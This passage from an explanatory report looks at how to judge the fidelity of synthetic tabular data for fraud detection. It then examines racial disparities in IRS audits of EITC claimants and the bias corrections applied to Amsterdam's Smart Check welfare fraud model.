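A more demanding test is whether a model can tell the two files apart. In the version that Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, developed, the analyst stacks the real and synthetic records and fits a model that estimates each record's chance p̂ of being synthetic. If c is the synthetic share of the combined file, usually one half, the propensity score mean-squared error is

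pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − c)²,

where N is the total number of records. With files of equal size, 0 means the model found no difference at all and 0.25 means it identified every record with certainty.

A perfect generator would still score slightly above 0, because a model always fits some chance differences. For a logistic regression with k coefficients and two files of equal size, Snoke and colleagues showed that the expected score is (k − 1)/(8N). In one of their simulations, k was 56 and N was 10,000, which gives 0.0007. The actual score divided by the expected score should be close to 1.

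A good ratio shows only that this model could not find a difference. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, made files by drawing each column separately from the real data, which removed all the links between columns. With a logistic regression that treated the columns separately, these files scored between 0.978 and 0.998 on four public datasets, where 1 means the model did no better than chance. Boosted decision trees, which can use combinations of columns, distinguished the same files from real data with an AUC of 0.956 to 0.995. Two earlier studies had found the same weakness.

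The files were almost useless for training. On a bank dataset, a classifier's F1 for the rare class fell from 0.533 when trained on real data to 0.016 with the synthetic files. An agency that reads "indistinguishable from real data" in a vendor's report should therefore ask which model was used to try to tell the two apart. Logistic regression can work if the analyst adds terms for pairs of columns, as Snoke and colleagues did in their simulations, but it will still miss relationships among three or more columns.

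### Typical and unusual records

A single score cannot distinguish a generator that produces unrealistic records from one that leaves out real kinds of people. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) proposes two metrics to separate these faults. The first, α-precision (P_α), is the share of synthetic records that fall inside the smallest region containing a share α of the real records, which are the most typical ones. The second, β-recall (R_β), is the share of real records that fall inside the smallest region containing the most typical share β of the synthetic records.

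α-precision, P_α, is the share of synthetic records that fall in the region holding a share α of the real ones. If the generator is perfect, the two shares are equal for every α, so 90 per cent of the synthetic records fall in the region that holds 90 per cent of the real ones. The usual summary of α-precision is 1 − 2∫₀¹ |P_α − α| dα, which is 1 for a perfect match, and β-recall has an equivalent. Alaa and colleagues proved that both curves are perfect only if the real and synthetic distributions are identical.

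That guarantee is stronger than any the simpler metrics offer, but it applies to exact regions and unlimited data. In practice, a neural network first maps the records into a space where a sphere can enclose the typical ones, and software then estimates the regions from a sample. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple checks on these and ten other metrics. In one check, the real data had ten clusters, and they removed nine of them from the synthetic data, either one at a time or all together gradually. A measure of coverage should fall clearly as clusters vanish, but the β-recall summary failed both versions.

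Every metric failed many of the checks, and the researchers concluded that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. With 64 columns, for instance, the best attainable α-precision was about 0.5, a score that indicated bad data with fewer columns. Two of the three authors had helped invent α-precision and β-recall, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as rivalry. The checks used artificial data, and a metric that fails some of them may still help people choose between generators.

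The metric's definition also poses a problem for audit selection, because at α = 0.9 it treats the least typical tenth of real taxpayers as outliers, and that tenth includes many of an audit classifier's targets.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

TSTR comes closest to the decision about whom to flag because it takes a classifier trained on synthetic data and tests it on real cases. If its AUC or F1 is close to that of a classifier trained on real data, the synthetic file contains most of what this type of classifier needs for its average performance. The two classifiers may still flag different people, and in the card-payment tests AUC rose even though the top of the ranking got worse.

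A TSTR score can also hold steady while the synthetic data becomes less realistic. When Zhang cut a generator to an eighth of its normal width, the part of the detection score that came from faulty links between columns nearly doubled, from 0.050 to 0.099, but F1 hardly changed. The classifier evidently did not rely on the lost links, though another classifier might.

### When 2 per cent of the records are wrong

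All these scores are averages or behave like them, so a small subgroup has little influence on them. In a hypothetical file of 10,000 returns, if the synthetic records for a subgroup of 200 looked nothing like the real ones but the other 9,800 were perfect, the scores would barely drop.

| Metric | Perfect file | With 2% of records badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| KS column score | 1 | At least 0.98 |
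| AUC of the best possible real-or-synthetic detector | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| pMSE | 0 | 0.005 |
| α-precision summary, subgroup in the tail | 1 | 0.9996 |
| TSTR AUC | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The TSTR figure is based on the assumption that the model does no better than chance at telling a fraudulent return from an honest one if either belongs to the subgroup. The detector's AUC of 0.52 would be lower, and therefore better, than every result for the modern generator that Zhang tested most fully, which scored between 0.55 and 0.61. But an agency that audits 1 per cent of returns could fill its whole flag list from the 200 people in the subgroup.

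The pMSE ratio does better than the raw scores here. With 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic records and 56 coefficients, chance alone would give a pMSE of about 0.0003, so 0.005 is roughly 15 times the value expected by chance. But the analyst would see this only if the model could pick out the subgroup, which a logistic regression could not do without the right combination of columns.

### Patterns that span several records

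The metrics above treat a file as a heap of separate records. Fraud often shows up only across several of them, as when a thief tests a stolen card with a burst of small payments. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, published a benchmark in April 2026 that covers four such patterns:

- the time between one card's payments, and whether short gaps tend to follow short gaps;
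- bursts of payments, and how long a card stays active;
- devices and internet addresses shared by several accounts;
- how often fraudulent cards trigger standard rules, such as more than three payments in an hour or over $1,000 in a day.

To put these metrics on one scale, Sajja divides the difference between the real and synthetic data by the difference between two random halves of the real data. A degradation ratio of 1 means the synthetic data differ from the real data only as much as the two halves differ from each other.

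Neither dataset could support all the tests. The IEEE-CIS data contain 590,540 online card payments, 3.5 per cent of them fraudulent, but too little information on devices. The Amazon Fraud Dataset lists devices and internet addresses for 151,112 purchases, but it has only one purchase per user and so no timing patterns. The four generators were CTGAN, TVAE (a variational autoencoder for tables), a Gaussian copula and TabularARGN, which builds each row one column at a time.

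| Generator | Correlation error, card data | TSTR AUC, card data | Average ratio for timing, bursts and rules, card data | Device-sharing ratio, Amazon data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVAE | 0.214 | 0.806 | 24.4 | 89.3 |
| CTGAN | 0.211 | 0.798 | 32.2 | 99.7 |
| TabularARGN | 0.183 | 0.681 | 36.3 | 17.2 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.186 | 0.523 | 39.0 | 81.6 |

A classifier trained on the real card data had an AUC of 0.903. One trained on the copula's synthetic data was barely better than guessing, even though that data had nearly the lowest correlation error. Correlation error can therefore be a poor measure of how useful synthetic data is for training a classifier.

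The ratios are easier to judge in ordinary units. For the rules, ratios of 20 to 23 mean that synthetic fraudsters triggered them at rates that were wrong by an average of 22 to 25 percentage points. A bank that set its alarms using such data would misjudge how often fraudsters trigger them. CTGAN's device-sharing ratio is much higher, at 99.7, but the underlying error is less than half a user per device. The ratio is so high because the two halves of the real data were almost identical, and the same error would produce an even higher ratio in a larger dataset.

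The timing results partly reflect the test's design. The generators did not produce card numbers, so Sajja assigned the synthetic payments at random to made-up cards, copying the real number of payments per card. Sajja considers this generous because it gave the generators a realistic set of cards they had not produced. But real payments assigned this way would lose their timing patterns too. The test shows what happens when a generator does not model customers, and it is less useful for ranking generators.

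#### CTGAN's two scores

Sajja's main example of a misleading TSTR score is CTGAN, which had the second-best AUC, 0.798, and the worst device-sharing ratio. The two figures come from different datasets and separately trained versions of CTGAN, so they cannot show that the same synthetic file did well on TSTR and badly on fraud rings.

On the card data alone, TSTR ranks the four generators in the same order as their behavioural scores. This is only weak evidence that TSTR tracks behavioural fidelity. Two rankings of four generators would match by chance one time in 24, and nearly all the spread in the behavioural scores comes from one of the five measures, whether short gaps follow short gaps. Averaged over the other four measures, the generators are nearly tied, with scores between 29.0 and 30.2. It is safer to conclude that a generator can rank best on TSTR and still reproduce behaviour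 poorly. TVAE had the best TSTR and behavioural scores, but its synthetic fraudsters triggered the rules at rates that were off by about 23 percentage points.

#### Why row-by-row generators lose fraud rings

All four generators produce each row independently of the others. Sajja offers a proof that such generators cannot reproduce the shared devices of a fraud ring. If a device has probability p of appearing in any row, and each of N users has one row, the number of users who share it has a mean of Np and a variance of at most Np. For a device expected to appear once, the chance that ten or more users share it is about one in nine million. In real data, a few devices have far more users than the rest.

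The proof deals with one device at a time, so it supports a narrower conclusion than Sajja draws. A generator can still repeat a device number that was common in the real file. TabularARGN repeated such numbers too often when Sajja trained it on only three columns, and its ratio rose to 207. But a row-by-row generator cannot create a new ring, because several rows would have to share a device that is not already common.

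A second proof shows that if payments are spread evenly over time, short gaps cannot tend to follow short gaps in such data. If payments bunch on certain days, even independent draws will produce runs of short gaps. This may be why TVAE's ratio on this measure was only 5.9, while the others ranged from 40 to 75.

Tax agencies also rely on links between records. For example, the IRS looks for two returns that claim the same child. A file of synthetic returns generated one at a time could pass every metric in this section up to and including TSTR, yet contain no realistic examples of such pairs.

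### Checking the task itself

The best remedy for a vague metric is to test the file on its intended task. Bowen and colleagues used decision trees to build a synthetic file from about 26,000 real people in a 1-in-1,000 sample who had not filed a tax return for 2012 and apparently did not need to. The team knew that economists wanted the file for simulating tax changes, so they wrote a simplified tax calculator, ran it on the real and synthetic files, and compared the number of people, average tax and total tax in each income band. The two files gave similar results.

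They also ran the same regression on both files, predicting wages from the other items, and measured how much the confidence intervals overlapped. Most of the estimates agreed well. The intervals for pensions and for tax withheld did not overlap, though the team thought this exaggerated the problem because both estimates were very precise. For tax withheld, the coefficient was 5.6 in the real data and 5.1 in the synthetic data.

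The general metrics had shown little sign of a problem. The pMSE test found no significant difference (p = 0.26), but its model left out combinations of columns, much like the model that failed to detect Zhang's scrambling. The pairwise correlations were more informative. Those involving dividends, tax-exempt interest and long-term capital gains were noticeably off, because few non-filers have such income. Bowen and colleagues were not concerned, which is reasonable for a study of low-income households, but this would be a serious defect for a model meant to detect undeclared investment income.

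*Synthetic Data Case Studies* (2023), the Urban Institute's later summary, draws the same two lessons: synthetic data can work well for tax simulation, and rarely used items are hard to match. Bowen and colleagues also expected synthetic data to give inaccurate estimates for complex statistical models, which would include audit classifiers, and planned a secure server where researchers could run such models on the real records.

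The institute and the IRS have since worked on a much larger file of actual tax returns. *Introducing library(tidysynthesis) and using it to create an IRS synthPUF* (Morrison, 2024) describes about 260,000 records with 207 items each, and a generator whose constraints make the records follow tax law. The plan was to keep the 2013 file internal and give the 2015 file to approved outside testers in March 2025. In December 2025, USAFacts, which publishes government statistics, was still recommending that the IRS use synthetic files to speed up and improve its public data.

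### Scores for subgroups and the tail

Because averages hide small groups, Bi and colleagues recommend calculating metrics such as α-precision and β-recall separately for each subgroup. A simpler check uses only counts. *Assessing, visualizing and improving the utility of synthetic data* (2021) shows that a table cell's propensity score is its synthetic count divided by its combined synthetic and real count. If two files of equal size contain 40 real farmers with foreign income and 10 synthetic ones, the score for that cell is 0.2, instead of the 0.5 that equal counts would give. An analyst can also treat the tail as a subgroup, for example by comparing only the returns with the largest deductions.

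These groups are hard to assess because they contain few real people. With 200 real and 200 synthetic records and the same 56 coefficients, even a perfect generator would have an expected pMSE of about 0.017, 50 times the figure for two files of 10,000. The raw score would therefore make the synthetic data look poor for every small group. The top 1 per cent of a 10,000-record file contains only 100 real returns, so a KS distance of up to 0.19 could be due to chance.

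TSTR is the hardest metric to estimate precisely in a small subgroup, because its precision depends mainly on the number of frauds. If a subgroup of 200 returns includes 4 frauds and its true AUC is 0.80, the typical error in the measured AUC is about 0.13. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take around 700 frauds. The AUC losses that Andrey and colleagues found with their best generator were mostly between 0.007 and 0.015, so an agency with a few hundred known frauds in total could not realistically detect them in a small subgroup.

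Räisä and colleagues found that all the metrics they tested change with dataset size, so analysts can at least avoid unfair comparisons between groups by drawing the same number of records from each. Comparing two real samples of that size would show how much of a score is noise.

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) generates large synthetic test sets for 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. This gives steadier figures, but they are only as accurate as the generator is for each subgroup, which is what an auditor of the file needs to find out. Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a perfect generator would fail in one or two of the 32 by chance.

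An unusually good score for a small group is also suspect, because the generator may have memorised the records of the few real people in it. Alaa and colleagues proposed a third metric, authenticity, which estimates the share of synthetic records that are not copies of real ones. An agency that finds high fidelity and low authenticity in the same subgroup has a privacy problem.

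## Racial disparity in IRS audits of EITC claimants

A faithful generator also copies any imbalance in its source data, such as the racial disparity in IRS audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million individual tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers, although its selection programs do not use race.

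This disparity arose without synthetic data. The programs that chose EITC returns for audit used filed returns, past audit results and government records about children. The gap was similar in other tax years between 2010 and 2018, and the IRS did not ask companies about building a simulated population until 2020.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from each person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Mortgage applications show how common each first name is among Black people and among others. Census data show the same for surnames and for block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. Bayes' rule combines the three clues:

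odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio.

Each ratio compares how common a clue is among Black people with how common it is among others. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen American is Black are 0.14. If a person's first name is three times as common among Black people, their surname twice as common and their block group four times as common, multiplying by these ratios raises the odds to 3.3, or a probability of about 77 per cent. This assumes that the clues are independent among people of the same race, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

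Let b be this probability, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not. The researchers estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a return with b = 0.77 as 77 per cent of a Black taxpayer's return and 23 per cent of someone else's. The second draws the best straight line through audit rates at different values of b, then compares the ends of the line, where b is 1 and 0. Both methods divide the same covariance by a different number:

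first estimate = Cov(Y, b) / [b̄(1 − b̄)], second estimate = Cov(Y, b) / Var(b),

where b̄ is the average of b.

The first estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black people more often than others with the same b. Suppose 100 people all have b = 0.5, and the IRS audits 4 per cent of the 50 who are Black and 2 per cent of the rest. The method counts everyone as half Black, so it gives both groups an audit rate of 3 per cent and finds no gap. The second estimate is too high if people with a high b face more audits for reasons other than their own race. For example, white people in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood may also have a high audit rate. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

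To check the conditions, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants, and voter records from six other states gave similar results. The two national estimates of the gap were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. At the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others.

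### The gap among EITC claimants

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC returns more often than others. In the researchers' main calculation, this accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Differences among EITC claimants account for 70 to 73 per cent, though that share ranges from 32 to 83 per cent under other reasonable ways of dividing the gap.

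At the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.0 per cent of Black claimants and 1.0 per cent of other claimants. Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?* expresses the same result as shares, with Black taxpayers making up 21 per cent of EITC claimants but facing 43 per cent of EITC audits.

Unmarried men who claimed dependants had the largest gap. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the audit rate for Black men in this group was about 14 times the national average, and the rate for the other men in it was about six times. Differences in income, family type and use of a tax preparer explain only part of the gap among EITC claimants. Comparing people who were alike in all three reduced the lower estimate of the gap from 1.96 to 1.42 percentage points.

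### Pursuing credits or total tax

To find out why the gap arose, the researchers needed to know who had underreported tax, including people the IRS would not normally have audited. They used nearly 72,000 random audits from the NRP, which check almost every line of a return. They ranked the EITC returns in this sample in four ways and each time selected the top 1.45 per cent, to match the share of EITC returns the IRS audited for 2014.

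Two of the rankings used the errors the random audits had found, which an agency could not know in advance. The other two used predictions from random forests trained on largely the same information the IRS has. In each pair, one ranking counted only overclaimed refundable credits (the EITC and two others), and the other counted all underreported tax.

| Ranking based on | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average tax underreported | Returns with a wrongly claimed dependant | Returns with underreported business income |
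|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 80% | 27% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33% | 31% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27% | 86% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 4% | 84% |

Changing the target from credits to total tax reversed the disparity. With the predictive models, it also raised the average amount found per audit by about 70 per cent. The IRS's actual selection, with audit rates of 3.00 and 1.04 per cent, most resembled the ranking by predicted credit overclaims.

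The cap on credits helps explain the reversal. The maximum EITC for 2014 was $6,143. If a mother claims a child who spent most of the year with a grandparent, most of her error may be an overclaimed credit. A roofer who earned $150,000 and reported $20,000 may also have wrongly received the EITC, but he owes much more in tax on the unreported income. He would rank far ahead of her by total underpaid tax, even though she could rank first by overclaimed credits.

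At the lower estimate, 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns included a wrongly claimed dependant, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. The study suggests that lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute to the gap, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

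Black claimants tended to underreport more tax on average, but the largest amounts came disproportionately from other claimants. Because the IRS audits so few claimants, those largest amounts matter more than the average in deciding whom to audit. Even among people who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS audited Black claimants more often. IRS officials have said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, so the selection did not meet the agency's own standard.

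Prediction errors added to the gap. Ranking claimants by actual credit overclaims would leave a difference of 1.08 percentage points, but ranking them by predictions raised it to 1.75. Among claimants who did not belong at the top of the ranking, the model wrongly selected 2.2 per cent of Black claimants and 0.9 per cent of others.

### The Dependent Database

About three-quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014 were selected through the Dependent Database, which also accounted for 78.5 per cent of the racial disparity in audits among EITC claimants. The program first compares each return with the Federal Case Registry, which lists child-support orders and custody, and Kidlink, which connects children's Social Security numbers with those of their parents. If these records contradict a claim, the program flags it as risky.

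A second model then scored the flagged returns. The IRS introduced this model in 2009 to find patterns in past audits. It contained 44 rules, each with a confidence value, for predicting that an audit would change the return.

GAO found that some risk scores in the database varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. This does not show that the scores caused the high audit rate for unmarried men with dependants, but an agency would need a good reason to keep such scores for more than 20 years without checking them. GAO also found that the second model could give a return a lower score for breaking more rules. For example, if scores are averaged, a return that breaks one rule with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9, while one that also breaks a rule with a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.7.

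The outside records have their own errors. In 2011 the IRS judged the custody registry too unreliable to justify freezing refunds automatically, but it kept using the registry to select returns for audit before paying refunds. Those audits also hold back the disputed credit until they end.

Kidlink often lacks information about fathers. Elzayn and colleagues found that the father's number was missing for 54 per cent of Black claimants' returns with children and 37 per cent of other claimants'. The mother's number was missing for about 15 per cent in both groups. If a father's number is missing, Kidlink cannot be used to confirm that the child is his.

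The team compared the database's findings about children with the results of random audits. The database wrongly marked 5 per cent of valid claims by Black taxpayers as high risk, compared with 3 per cent of those by others. It was also poor at its main task, missing 76 per cent of invalid claims by Black taxpayers and 84 per cent of those by others. Both differences between the groups raise the relative audit rate for Black claimants.

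Another problem is how the IRS records audits of people who do not answer its letters. Between fiscal 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 per cent of audits selected by the database closed because the taxpayer never replied. If the IRS has not yet paid the refund, it withholds the credit and counts the audit as having resulted in a change. Some of these people may have been entitled to the credit but moved house, did not understand the letter or could not produce the documents. A model trained on these results may partly learn to predict who is unlikely to reply.

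IRS researchers found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond to audits. But IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest that many non-respondents were eligible for the EITC. They also estimated that non-response exaggerates error rates by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others. If so, it would explain little of the racial gap.

### The case for auditing EITC claims

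Estimates put the share of EITC payments that are improper at around 25 per cent, including honest mistakes, and the programme costs about $64 billion a year. The law requires the IRS to plan how it will reduce improper payments, and audits have been part of those plans. The high audit rate also stems from a 1997 agreement between House Republicans and the Clinton administration to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stronger enforcement.

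Mail audits are also cheap. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $23 in staff time if the return has little or no business income and about $370 if it has more than $25,000 in business receipts. The more expensive audits would make up 3 per cent of the total under the predicted-credit ranking and 93 per cent under the predicted-total ranking, so switching to the latter would raise the average cost from about $33 to $345. For the extra $312, the IRS would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax per audit, which makes the switch worthwhile if Congress pays for it.

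With a fixed budget, the cheap audits look better. On these averages, audits chosen by the credit ranking find about $150 in overclaimed credits for each dollar of staff time, while those chosen by the total-tax ranking find about $30 in underreported tax. A smaller programme could concentrate on the largest cases, which would narrow the difference. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* reports that the IRS says limited resources have pushed it towards simple audits by mail, and these figures help explain why.

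The IRS could reduce the disparity without auditing more businesses. Elzayn and colleagues tested rankings that held fixed the share of audits going to claimants with substantial business income. Under that limit, the total-tax rankings selected more Black claimants than before, but still fewer than the credit rankings or the IRS's actual methods did. In another test, they dropped six of their credit-prediction model's inputs, all of which differed strongly by race. The model found about as much underreported tax as before, with a much smaller disparity.

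The remaining disagreement is about what audits are for, and a more accurate classifier would not settle it. Someone who sees the EITC mainly as a spending programme may think the IRS should prioritise stopping improper payments, while someone who sees a dollar of hidden income as no different from a dollar of overclaimed credit would choose the total-tax ranking.

### Doubts about the study

IRS specialists told GAO that the estimates were preliminary and might change with better ways of estimating race. This caution is reasonable because the upper and lower limits depend on conditions that the researchers could check only among registered voters they could match. They matched 47 per cent of the North Carolina records, and EITC claimants who vote under the same name and address may differ from other claimants.

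But the main result held up under many checks, including estimating race from neighbourhood alone. IRS research also confirmed a disparity, although one of the researchers, Thomas Hertz, co-authored the original study. In a more independent working paper, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson found a gap among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. IRS rules prevented the team from publishing details of the real selection model, so the published evidence on the agency's target comes mainly from official descriptions and from simulated rankings that produce similar results. The simulations leave out some practical limits, such as which questions an examiner can settle by mail and how many people will reply, and they do not measure how much audits deter other taxpayers from cheating. An agency that adopted the total-tax ranking might therefore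 collect less than the table suggests.

### How the IRS responded

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. That September its commissioner, Danny Werfel, promised Congress that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits in fiscal 2024 (Werfel, in *Commissioner Werfel Letter on Audit Disparity Issues*).

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53 per cent from 183,607. The division shifted staff to other cases, so its total number of new audits hardly changed.

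Reducing the number of audits does not by itself make selection fairer. If the IRS halved the audit rate for every group, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as others to be audited. Concentrating audits on the highest scores could raise that ratio, as in the earlier example of two subgroups.

In 2024 the IRS also replaced the 2009 scoring model. The new model picked largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate in a pilot, but many of its audits ended because taxpayers did not reply or sent too little evidence. The agency worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers. This helped most with mothers' numbers, while Black and Hispanic fathers' numbers were still more likely to be missing than white fathers' numbers.

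Two further pilots dealt more directly with how the IRS chooses returns to audit. One, due to start in fiscal 2025, was to test a machine-learning replacement for the Dependent Database's rules. The other, which began in August 2024, used mail audits to check business expenses on returns that claimed refundable credits. It could show whether the IRS can pursue business errors without the cost of a full field audit. There are no known public results from either pilot, and no known newer public estimate of the disparity.

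In May 2025 TIGTA criticised the IRS for not setting goals to reduce the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. It had already done a preliminary analysis of the new scoring model, but said it was too early to report results while many audits were still open.

The most recent figures by tax year show a mixed picture. IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* gives the numbers of audits closed and in progress, from which the following rates come:

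| Tax year | EITC returns audited | All individual returns audited |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.05% | 0.48% |
| 2019 | 0.79% | 0.32% |
| 2022 | 0.75% | 0.29% |
| 2023, so far | 0.32% | 0.10% |

EITC claimants faced fewer audits for 2022 than for 2017, but the ratio of their audit rate to the rate for all individual returns rose from 2.2 to 2.6. The ratio for 2023 is above 3, but it may fall because mail audits that take place before refunds are paid start early, and more complicated audits come later.

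Staff cuts have made it harder to switch to more demanding audits. Taxgirl reports that IRS examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the agency will keep auditing refundable credits by mail because such audits are cost-effective. If that is right, the total number of audits could fall while the IRS's reasons for choosing EITC claimants stay the same.

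### What a generator would copy

Suppose the IRS trained a generator on its ordinary EITC audits and gave the synthetic data to a contractor. The data would overrepresent Black claimants relative to the population, but the labels would be a bigger problem. The overrepresentation need not distort the scores if it is the same among honest and dishonest returns.

A mail audit that checks whether a taxpayer can claim a child usually does not check business income. If a roofer hides $100,000 but correctly claims his children, the examiner may close the case without a change. A generator that accurately reproduces audit records would then create more records like his and label them compliant. A classifier trained on this synthetic data could learn to overlook the people who would come first in a ranking by total underreported tax.

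Non-response could distort the labels too. In a hypothetical example, the IRS audits 1,000 people in each of two subgroups, and 700 in each made an error. Of the 300 people with correct returns, 60 in the first subgroup and 120 in the second fail to reply, and the IRS counts their returns as errors. The recorded error rates are therefore 76 and 82 per cent, although the true rate in both subgroups is 70 per cent. A classifier that could tell the subgroups apart would score the second about 0.36 higher in log odds. In the earlier example, a shift of only 0.2 gave one subgroup 1.7 times the audit rate of the other. The real effect would be much smaller if the IRS is right that non-response exaggerates error rates equally across races.

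Training the generator on random audits would avoid most of the problem with unchecked business income, but it would not supply the missing data on fathers. The random forests in the study were trained on real random audits, and selecting returns by predicted credit overclaims still produced a larger disparity than selecting them by actual overclaims. A generator that copied the same inputs perfectly would leave the classifier with the same weakness.

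The contractor would also find it hard to detect the disparity. Estimating race requires names and detailed addresses, which a privacy-conscious agency would remove from the file. The IRS could add the estimated probability b as a column before training the generator, but the generator would have to preserve the link between b and audits. If the synthetic data kept only four-fifths of the covariance between b and Y, and the distribution of b stayed the same, both estimates of the gap would fall by a fifth. A real gap of 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points would appear as about 1.6 to 2.3.

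### What a simulator would leave out

A simulator built from public statistics, such as SimoN, would not copy the IRS's past choices about whom to audit or its treatment of people who did not reply. Because census tables include race, the simulator could also assign a race to each simulated person, which would let developers measure disparities directly. But if its designers mostly wrote scripts about wrongly claimed children, a classifier trained on the simulated data could repeat the disparity of the credit rankings, even with no real audits in its training data.

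The simulator would probably also leave out the gaps in Kidlink. Its program creates the parents and children, so its data link every child to a father. If developers tested a rule that flags men whom birth records do not link to the children they claim, it would flag no honest biological father in the simulation. In real records, it would flag many, and a larger share of Black fathers than of others. Designers could imitate the problem by deleting fathers' numbers from 54 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 37 per cent of others', but they know those figures only because researchers examined the real files.

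## Group disparities in European welfare fraud models

An agency that finds a disparity in its flag list, as the IRS did, may try to remove it by changing the training data. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In tests, the change removed most of the model's bias against people with foreign nationalities. But in a 2023 trial on live applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men.

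The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, acknowledges that the city could not recreate its original split between training and test cases. Some results for the corrected model differ from those in the city's bias report, though they support the same conclusions.

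### How Amsterdam built the model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from a city adviser showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial review, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

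The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of classifier that lets people see how much each item adds to a score. It used 15 items, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

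Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff's labels were partly subjective, so the model could pick up their prejudices. The training data was also unrepresentative, because more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people on benefits.

### Whom the first version wrongly flagged

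The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

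Caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city knew this only because it had run the same test on its staff, which is unusual.

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
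| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the group's flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth is worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that city staff judged 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others in these data to need investigation. When those rates differ, an imperfect model can't equalise all four measures. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second because it wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations.

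### Reweighting the training data

The city reweighted its past cases to correct the model. Among the cases that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the rest, it did the reverse.

The standard formula described earlier shows how strong such a change can be. If half of all cases in a file needed investigation but 60 per cent of one group's did, the formula would give the group's cases that needed investigation a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and its other cases a weight of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The group's rate in the weighted file would then be 50 per cent, and a classifier that could recognise its members would lower their scores by about 0.41 in log odds, twice the shift in the earlier example of two subgroups.

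Reweighting removes the link between foreign nationality and recorded errors whether or not that link is real. Past investigators supplied the labels, so the training file can't show whether foreigners' applications really contained more errors or the investigators were too quick to find fault with them.

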